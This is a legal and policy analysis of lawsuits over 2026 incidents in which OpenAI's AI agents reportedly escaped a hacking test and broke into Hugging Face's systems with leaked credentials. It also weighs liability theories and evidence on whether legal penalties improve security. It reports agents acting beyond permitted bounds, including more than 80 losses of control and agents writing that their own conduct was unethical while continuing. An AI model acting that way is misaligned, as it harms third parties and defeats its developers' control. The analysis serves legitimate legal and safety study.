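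In a longer response to California, quoted by Smalley, the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems, and created a framework for finding and disclosing further incidents. It promised to keep working constructively with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that Pusateri also said most of the cases identified were of low severity and had little or no impact.

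Bonta disputes the claim of openness. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He served one of those subpoenas at the end of September in an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A judge can settle this dispute by looking at what OpenAI handed over. Outsiders cannot check whether most of the undisclosed incidents were minor until OpenAI describes them.

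OpenAI's main objection is that the state seems to be singling it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has found. The facts largely support this, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have all reported that their models broke into outside systems. In a negligence dispute, that would help OpenAI argue that even competent developers had not yet learned how to contain their agents. However, the tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper* also followed their industry's practice but lost. The argument also gets weaker with each incident another developer discloses.

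The objection is stronger as an argument about the remedy. An injunction would bind only OpenAI, so its competitors could keep running the same tests without the same safeguards, while a statute would apply to all of them.

### Florida, Alabama and Australia

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, seven weeks before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) is about ChatGPT. Its claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. The injunction would affect tests like the one in July, but OpenAI can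 object that it should address the same subject as the lawsuit, which concerns a chatbot's effects on its users.

Alabama has issued a subpoena, which demands information and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

In June, an OpenAI agent got into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the breach "completely unacceptable". The Australian government could also try to sue in California under section 502. It would have standing because it owns the computers, but it would face the same difficulty as LASST in proving knowledge.

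### What Civil Code 1714.46 leaves to prove

LASST expects OpenAI to argue that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. To block this defense, LASST cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The section bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

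A careless defendant can sometimes avoid liability by showing that someone else's independent and unforeseeable act came between the carelessness and the harm. The section rules out this defense for an agent's acts. Without it, a developer might have argued in court that its agent's decision to attack a stranger was such an act.

But removing a defence does not prove the plaintiff's case. When OpenAI says that nobody at the company knew about the attack, it is denying something that LASST must prove under section 502, and it can do so without mentioning the agents' autonomy.

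Section 1714.46 bars OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted on their own, but it expressly lets defendants present evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI may therefore argue that no reasonable developer would have expected a model to attack another company to learn how a test was scored. The two arguments are nearly the same, and the first judges to apply the section will have to decide how to distinguish them. If they give developers wide freedom to argue that an agent's behaviour was a surprise, the section will achieve little.

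The plaintiff must also prove causation, which would be easy for Hugging Face because OpenAI has admitted that its agents carried out the attack. But defendants can point to other people's mistakes, and OpenAI would no doubt mention that its agents used credentials Hugging Face had leaked.

The section refers to a harm to the plaintiff, which is another problem for LASST. The agents harmed Hugging Face, and LASST's loss came from its decision to spend time on the attack, so OpenAI may argue that the section does not apply to this suit.

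### If an agent is like an employee

Employers must pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. A plaintiff who persuaded a court to treat AI agents as employees would have to prove that the agent committed a wrong and did so as part of its job, but what OpenAI's managers knew in May would not matter.

The argument that OpenAI never wanted the agents to leave the test would not help it much. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus and overturned it, although his employer had ordered its drivers in writing not to obstruct other buses. The employer still had to pay because the driver was trying to win passengers for it. Employers usually escape liability only when the employee acted for purely personal reasons. In *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), California's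 supreme court held that a hospital was not liable for a technician who sexually assaulted a patient. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to do better on the task OpenAI had set them, which is much closer to the bus driver's motive.

Proving that the agent committed a wrong is harder. An employee can be guilty of knowingly breaking into a computer, but a program is not legally a person with knowledge of its own. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in unexpected ways.

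LASST quotes agents' written reasoning that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical" and, in another case, "clearly infrastructure hacking", which resembles evidence of a guilty mind. A court could ask whether a human employee who did and wrote the same things would be liable, which is roughly what Ramakrishnan proposes and what Ohm's Senate testimony implied. But a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of why it acted. If such text became the main evidence against developers, they would have a reason to record less of it, even though it is one of the best ways to find out what an agent is doing.

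Judges have another reason to be cautious, because the civil claim under section 502 depends on the same definitions as the crimes. A judge who attributed an agent's "knowledge" to OpenAI in a civil case would make it easier to prosecute developers for break-ins that no human intended. Congress is still debating whether to take that step in federal law.

### If an agent is like a dangerous animal

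The law on animals deals with something that acts on its own but cannot be sued. It divides animals into two groups. The owner of a wild animal, such as a tiger, pays for the injuries it causes however carefully the owner kept it. The owner of a domestic animal generally pays without proof of carelessness only if the owner knew, or had reason to know, that this animal was unusually dangerous. (Many states, including California, have stricter rules for dog bites.)

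*Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus* (1957) shows how strict the rule for wild animals is. A small dog frightened a trained circus elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a woman inside. The English judge thought this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow but held the circus liable because the law treats elephants as a dangerous species.

If courts treated AI agents like wild animals such as elephants, a plaintiff would have to prove only whose agent it was and that it caused the harm. That would be hard to justify for an agent that books flights. Treating agents like domestic animals would be more sensible, because the plaintiff would have to show that the developer knew, or had reason to know, of the agent's dangerous tendency. Hugging Face would have strong evidence of that knowledge, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had seen agents reach the internet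 without permission. Hugging Face would not need to show that anybody at OpenAI knew of the attack itself. California's figure of more than 80 losses of control would be most useful here, if OpenAI knew of enough of them before July.

The comparison with animals is weaker on the type of loss, because the liability rules developed to compensate people for injuries and damaged property. A court would have to extend those rules to cover stolen data and the cost of an investigation. They would fit better if an agent injured patients by shutting down a hospital's equipment.

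### If an agent is like a defective product

Florida treats ChatGPT as a product subject to liability, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. In a product liability case, the plaintiff must prove that the product had a defect when it left the maker, and that the defect caused an injury or damaged property other than the product itself. California's rules are fairly generous to plaintiffs. Once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Bystanders can sue as well as customers.

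Those rules suit cases where a business buys an agent that then attacks a third company. They fit the Hugging Face attack poorly because OpenAI had not put the main model on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, was also running in the test, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. But the test used reduced safeguards, so OpenAI could say that its customers received a different product.

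It is also unclear what the defect would be. The models performed well at hacking, which is the ability OpenAI was testing. The sealed environment that should have contained them failed, but OpenAI never sold that environment to anyone. TechSpot reports that some security researchers in July similarly blamed human error in setting up the test rather than a new kind of danger from AI. If they are right, Hugging Face would do better to sue OpenAI for ordinary negligence in running a hazardous experiment than to base its claim on the agents' conduct. It would then have to overcome the economic loss rule, perhaps by arguing that the agents damaged its servers.

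None of the three comparisons gives a victim like Hugging Face a secure claim for its financial losses. The employee comparison most closely fits what happened in July, but it requires a court to find that a machine had knowledge. A legislature could avoid choosing among them by setting the rule itself, as Trahan's CLAIM Act would by imposing strict liability.

### Why Hugging Face has not sued

Hugging Face has the best case of any plaintiff. It owns or leases the computers, so it can sue directly under section 502. If it proved a violation, it could recover what it reasonably spent checking whether the intruders had altered its systems. The economic loss rule might keep it from recovering that cost in a negligence suit. It would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

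*Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly demanded the full record of what the agents did, so that researchers could study it, and $100m worth of computing power for building cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by 27 July. Delangue presented the attack as a problem for the whole field, not just a failure by one company.

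He may simply mean it. Hugging Face also has commercial reasons to avoid court. The reported damage was limited, so a judgment might come to a few million dollars at most, far less than the $100m he asked for. OpenAI's lawyers would be entitled to examine Hugging Face's own security, beginning with the leaked credentials. Hugging Face depends on good relations with AI developers, who publish models on its site, and OpenAI is one of its customers. Nvidia has invested in both companies. Whitmer told WIRED that Hugging Face had not acted for "structural reasons", which may refer to ties like these, but nobody at Hugging Face has confirmed any of them as the reason.

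These reasons would apply to many other victims of AI agents, since the companies that agents are most likely to break into often do business with the companies that build the agents. If such victims don't sue, enforcement falls to non-profits that struggle to show a loss and to attorneys general who can pursue only a few cases. Hugging Face could still sue, because section 502 gives an owner at least three years to do so, in this case until July 2029.

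## Evidence on whether legal penalties improve security

No country has made software vendors or AI developers broadly liable for weak security for long enough to measure the result. The nearest evidence comes from US breach notification laws, which require companies to tell people when their data has been stolen. These laws make a breach more expensive, although they do not punish weak security itself. The company has to send letters, answer worried customers and sometimes face lawsuits from people who would otherwise never have known about the breach. California's law took effect in 2003 and the last states followed in 2018, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet.

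### Breach notification laws

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. They used complaints victims made to the FTC between 2002 and 2009. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at 5.7% (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%).

Romanosky and colleagues could not tell which complaints resulted from breaches, so they measured all reported identity theft. By their account, companies' breaches cause at most 35% of the cases whose source is known. If that share holds for all cases, theft from breaches would have had to fall by at least 17% for the total to fall by 6.1%. That is a large effect for laws that mainly require companies to send letters, especially as one survey found that 44% of identity theft victims had ignored the letters they received.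 Some of the fall could also have come from consumers closing accounts rather than companies improving their security. Laws that were stricter in several ways, including letting individuals sue, did no better than the others.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) uses about twenty years of identity theft reports to the FTC to estimate the effects of individual provisions in these laws. Its synthetic control method compares each state with a weighted mix of other states that had a similar record before the law changed. Identity theft reports fell by 9.6% where companies had to notify a state regulator, but by only 3.4% where consumers gained a right to sue, and the latter effect faded over time. These rights to sue generally concern late or missing notices rather than the weak security that allowed the breach, so they are a poor test of liability for the breach itself.

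Studies that count breaches instead of identity theft disagree. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) used a non-profit's list of breaches from 2005 to 2019. It found no fall in the number or size of breaches under any type of law, and the early fall in identity theft disappeared over the full period. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (Kim, Wang and Wu, 2024) made a similar comparison between states and found significantly fewer breaches at companies subject to the laws. Those companies were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

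Both studies count only breaches that someone discovered and disclosed, and a notification law changes how many companies disclose. An increase in disclosure could have hidden a real improvement in Vaaler and Greenwood's figures. It is harder to explain the fall that Kim and colleagues found by a change in disclosure, although a company that must announce every breach it finds has a reason not to look, which could also lower the count. Kim and colleagues' evidence on executives and controls is more persuasive because it does not rely on breach counts.

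*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) directly measured one precaution, running newer server software. Many websites reveal which version they run, and older versions often contain known flaws. Among 213,810 companies, those with headquarters in California ran software about 2% newer, or roughly ten days, after the state's disclosure law than they otherwise would have. The busiest websites ran software about a month newer. The comparison probably understates the effect because the law also covered companies elsewhere that had Californian customers, but ten days is still a small improvement.

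Many notification laws exempt encrypted data. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), the economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found that this exemption led more hospitals to encrypt. But hospitals that encrypted reported no fewer data losses, and they reported more from internal fraud and missing computers, perhaps because staff had become less careful. The wording of the exemption also matters. Kesari found that identity theft reports fell by 11.5%, the largest fall for any provision, where the law still required notice if the thief had also taken the encryption key.

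### Lawsuits, fines and false security claims

*Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* covers more than 230 federal lawsuits over breaches between 2000 and 2010. The odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher if people had lost money, and six times lower if the company offered them free credit monitoring. Companies that offer monitoring may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a company can reduce its legal risk cheaply after a breach instead of paying to prevent one. The study examines which companies get sued and which cases settle. It does not measure whether the defendants' security improved, and there appears to be no good study that does.

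A pending lawsuit was not enough to make BerriAI cancel a master key it knew about. Mercor's contractors were already suing the company over the March attack when, in late May, its staff failed to cancel the key that led to the October attack. One startup's lapse cannot show how companies respond to lawsuits on average.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the British version of it, regulators can fine companies that protect personal data badly, without a victim having to prove a loss. They can fine both the company that uses vulnerable software and the company that supplies it, as happened in two British cases that resemble disputes over software supply chains. In 2020 the British regulator fined Ticketmaster £1.25m after attackers tampered with another company's chatbot on its payment page. In 2025 it fined Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service,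 £3.1m over a ransomware attack that began through an account without multi-factor authentication.

It is less clear whether such fines make other companies more careful. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a cloud provider and found that the GDPR led EU companies to store 26% less data than comparable American ones. This improves security by leaving less data for thieves to steal. But the GDPR also restricts how companies collect and use data, so the study cannot isolate the effect of fines for poor security.

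Cases under the False Claims Act sometimes reveal how secure a government contractor was. In January 2021 the defence contractor MORSECORP gave itself a security score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government sent it a subpoena, and it paid $4.6m to settle in 2025. The timing is good evidence that the investigation prompted the company to correct its score, but weaker evidence that it improved security, because a company can correct a score without fixing anything. Researchers also see only the contractors that the government caught.

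### Medical malpractice and medical devices

Researchers have studied legal deterrence for much longer in medicine than in software security. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello et al., 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link between deaths and doctors' risk of being sued, and five found limited evidence of one.

Military hospitals allow an unusually good comparison, because active-duty members of the US armed forces could not sue over their care there but their families could. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that the hospitals spent about 5% less on patients who could not sue, without measurable harm to their health. Apparently, some of the care that doctors gave for fear of lawsuits did little good. But in five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2006, Zenon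 Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable hospital complications gradually rose afterwards.

Liability may still work despite these generally weak results. Researchers who examined 1984 hospital records from New York estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim. Insurers also usually pay the damages, and they often charge careful and careless doctors similar premiums. In the model of liability, a low chance of having to pay also weakens deterrence, and victims of software attacks are unlikely to sue. The comparison with doctors is less useful for a company that faces one large claim from thousands of customers.

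Anaesthetists are a more encouraging example. In the 1980s, when their malpractice premiums were high, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began studying insurers' files on past claims. Many patients had died or suffered brain damage because nobody noticed in time that they were not getting enough oxygen. The profession adopted better monitoring, and both deaths and premiums fell. New monitoring devices became available at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed. Software companies would struggle to do the same as long as their lawyers discourage written findings and withhold them from insurers.

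The best evidence on innovation also comes from medicine. Vitek, a small Texas company, made jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. The implants broke down inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending them. It and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) that patents for implants fell by about a third compared with patents for other medical devices, while patents for the materials did not fall significantly. In 1998 Congress passed a law to protect suppliers of such materials.

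DuPont's position resembles that of an open-source maintainer, who earns little or nothing from a package that companies build into valuable products. The study therefore supports exempting volunteers more than exempting vendors. Even for volunteers, the comparison may exaggerate the danger, because injured patients can claim far more than companies whose losses are purely financial.

In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), however, Galasso and Luo found that limits on doctors' liability reduced patents for medical devices, probably because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment. More liability for software companies could similarly increase their demand for security tools. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation in either case, and an especially poor one for open-source software.

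### Inspections and prosecutions in other industries

*What Works? A Systematic Review of Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, combined the results of dozens of studies. Punishment on its own had a small and uncertain effect on companies' offences. The most reliable results came from combining several measures, such as inspections, penalties and help with compliance.

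Fines seem to work well where regulators can easily see violations. American paper mills have to measure and report what they discharge into rivers. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005) that one extra fine reduced statewide violations by about two-thirds the following year. Most of the improvement came from mills that had not been fined but saw that the regulator was serious. A software company rarely has a comparable measurement to report, so its managers may reasonably expect a lapse to go unnoticed.

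The evidence is strongest for inspections, because California's workplace safety agency chose some of the companies it inspected at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that could have been chosen but were not. It reported 9.4% fewer injuries at the inspected workplaces and no detectable loss of jobs. This supports inspecting build servers and key storage. It is weaker support for inspecting AI tests, because inspectors would have no agreed precautions to check for.

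There is much less evidence on prosecuting individual managers. Few managers face charges, so researchers often ask people what they would do in hypothetical situations. Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson presented cases such as price-fixing and bribery to business students and executives in *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (1996). The threat of punishment made little difference to people who already thought the conduct was wrong, but it did deter others. Few managers see a delay in replacing keys as immoral, so the threat might influence them. But bribery is a deliberate choice, and security failures often come from something nobody thought about. The cases against Joe Sullivan and SolarWinds don't provide much evidence either, because both mainly concerned what people said about security.

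### Which precautions software companies take

*Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (Williams and Migues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of current practice. It draws on interviews in 2022 and 2023 with 61 people at nine companies, and scores each company on 73 security tasks from 0 (not started) to 1 (fully in place). Requiring people to log in properly averaged 1.00, and automatic scanning for flaws averaged 0.97. Companies had mostly adopted these measures before supply-chain attacks became a major concern.

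The nine companies had made much less progress on the precautions most relevant to the LiteLLM attacks. Choosing and vetting outside components averaged 0.23, and monitoring build servers for suspicious behaviour scored 0.18. Using credentials that expire quickly scored 0.22, although this would have made BerriAI's exposed key useless long before October. All nine companies had strong security teams, so most others probably do less. One researcher conducted and scored all the interviews, and confidentiality agreements prevent anyone else from checking the scores. The interviews took place before the 2026 attacks.

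Adoption scores for security tasks offer a clue about the effect of legal pressure. The US government was starting to require suppliers to provide a list of their software's components, but providing one had an adoption score of only 0.19, and using a supplier's list scored 0.03. Some interviewees may have seen the lists as a formality that nobody yet strictly enforced. By contrast, Williams and Migues rank checking software licences among the ten most widely adopted tasks, though they give two different scores for it (0.89 and 0.73). A company that ignores a licence risks a copyright claim from an identifiable owner, but licence checks are also easier to automate than most security work, so legal risk is only part of the explanation.

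University researchers at the Secure Software Supply Chain Center (S3C2) organised a series of private summits with practitioners. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) describes a meeting of 12 people from nine companies. Participants said they required component lists from suppliers mostly to comply with government rules, and had no clear way to use them. Some companies put developers' productivity ahead of security.

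A year later, ten people from eight organisations discussed what persuades executives to spend more on security. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports that internal exercises showing a real attack often worked, and that developers were more likely to adopt a precaution if it fitted easily into their work. The discussion of security culture was about leadership and convenience, not lawsuits. That is unsurprising because American vendors had little liability to fear, and it does not show how they would react to greater liability.

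At the August 2024 summit, government officials told Miller and colleagues that some contractors had asked for extra money to meet the requirement to attest to their security practices, and that some companies had avoided it by making their projects open source. The officials welcomed the switch to open source because anyone could then inspect the code. If a liability law exempted all open-source software, including software published by businesses, companies could also avoid paying victims by making their software open source.

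### What changed at AI developers after the 2026 incidents

The first known lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack came on 29 September 2026, about ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. By then OpenAI had locked away the main model, delayed other training runs, and published its own report and an independent one. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins by their models, but there was no sign that anyone had sued them over those incidents.

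The law may still have influenced these early steps. OpenAI's lawyers could have expected a lawsuit from the day of the announcement, and a company that expects to be sued may want to show that it acted responsibly. OpenAI also had other reasons to act, since it did not yet understand why its agents had escaped and another escape could have disrupted its research again.

OpenAI disclosed more incidents after the lawsuit and a subpoena from California's attorney general, which came at about the same time. Its public list grew from 19 incidents in mid-October to 27 by the time California sued, and it had allegedly told the state about more than 80. That gap is the clearest sign so far that governments can use legal pressure to obtain information a company would not otherwise publish. But outsiders were also pressing OpenAI, for example by revealing the incident involving a German wiki.

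The agreement by six large companies to hire outside auditors is even harder to attribute to legal penalties. It came out of a White House accord that companies signed on the day of the first lawsuit, so they must have negotiated the accord beforehand, under political rather than legal pressure.

Most of these changes concern reporting and review. OpenAI says it has also strengthened safeguards across its research systems, but it has not published enough for outsiders to tell when it made each change or whether its agents now escape less often. Fewer reported incidents would not prove that escapes had become less frequent, because the company decides which incidents to report and how many tests to run.

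### Reputation, customers, regulators and insurers

Companies might improve their security without any threat of damages if breaches drove customers away. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether customers left Home Depot, an American hardware chain, after it lost 56 million card numbers in 2014. They compared 188 Home Depot shops within three miles of a Lowe's, its main rival, with 114 that had no Lowe's so close, reasoning that customers could easily switch if there was a Lowe's nearby. They used one bank's debit card records for 20 weeks and found no fall in sales.

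Most shoppers evidently kept shopping at Home Depot, but the estimated effect on sales is imprecise. Its margin of error includes a fall of about 16%. The estimate for customer visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The method would miss any loss that affected both groups of shops equally.

Business customers may react more strongly, as Meta did when it paused its work with Mercor. An AI developer that sells to banks and hospitals has similar reasons to worry about its reputation. But the victim of an AI agent's attack is often not the developer's customer, and so cannot punish the developer by taking business elsewhere.

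Publicity can influence companies that were not involved in an incident. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson studied press releases in which the US workplace safety agency named companies that had broken its rules. One press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. Lawsuits also create publicity, so companies that improve after a lawsuit may not be responding to the damages.

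The effect of liability is also hard to isolate, because a vendor that improves its security in 2027 could be responding to its insurer, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, an attack on a competitor, or the risk of being sued.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Reported breach counts are an unreliable measure of whether a liability law improves security, because nobody knows how many breaches go undiscovered. Suppose a new law cuts the true number from 100 a year to 80, but better monitoring raises the share that companies find and report from 50% to 75%. The official count would rise from 50 to 60, and the law would seem to have failed. If companies instead stopped looking for breaches because they feared being sued, the count could fall while security got worse.

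If vendors in one country improve their security, criminals may move to another, which would make the law look more effective than it is worldwide. A single tampered package can cause thousands of breaches in a day, so one unusual attack can outweigh years of gradual improvement.

Court records provide little evidence on whether legal penalties improve security. Most lawsuits that survive a motion to dismiss end in settlements, in which the defendant usually admits nothing and no judge decides whether its security was reasonable. Researchers can see how much a company paid but often can't tell what it did wrong. Companies that get sued have also usually just had a serious breach, which would lead most of them to improve their security even without a lawsuit.

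### A study of the EU's new liability rules

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by studying the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. Some member states will probably miss the December 2026 deadline for writing it into national law, so a study could compare vendors in those states with vendors in states that meet it.

A study of whether legal penalties improve security should measure precautions that outsiders can observe, such as how quickly vendors fix known flaws, whether devices have default passwords, and whether companies leave working keys in public code, rather than reported breaches. Murciano-Goroff obtained old server records from the Internet Archive, which stores copies of websites, so researchers could recover some of the data from before a change in the law.

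The directive lets only individuals claim, so it should affect consumer products more than software sold only to businesses. That provides a second comparison. Suppose that half of all products in each group originally received fixes within 30 days, and that the share then rose by these invented amounts:

| | States that acted on time | Late states |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | 12 points | 6 points |
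| Business products | 7 points | 4 points |
| Difference | 5 points | 2 points |

The estimated effect of the directive would be 3 percentage points (5 minus 2). Subtracting the change in business products removes most of the effects of insurers, new tools and the Cyber Resilience Act, if they affected both types of product similarly.

The main difficulty is that a large vendor usually sells the same product throughout the EU, so it would improve the product's security in every state or in none. The study would have to focus on products sold mainly in one country, such as heating controls from a national supplier. The makers of these products are often small and may have too little money to fear a large claim, so the results might not apply to large vendors such as Microsoft. A state that adopts its law late might also apply it to products sold since December 2026, which would give vendors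 there the same reason to improve as vendors elsewhere. If the delays last only a few months, there may be too little time to see a difference.

Too few companies build the most capable AI models to allow a similar comparison between developers. Outside evaluators could instead run the same containment test at each developer every few months and count how many agents escape per 10,000. The evaluators would need enough access to choose when to test, so that a developer could not tighten its safeguards just for the test. A drop in escapes after a new law would be much better evidence of the law's effect than the number of incidents developers choose to publish, though it would not prove that the law caused the drop.
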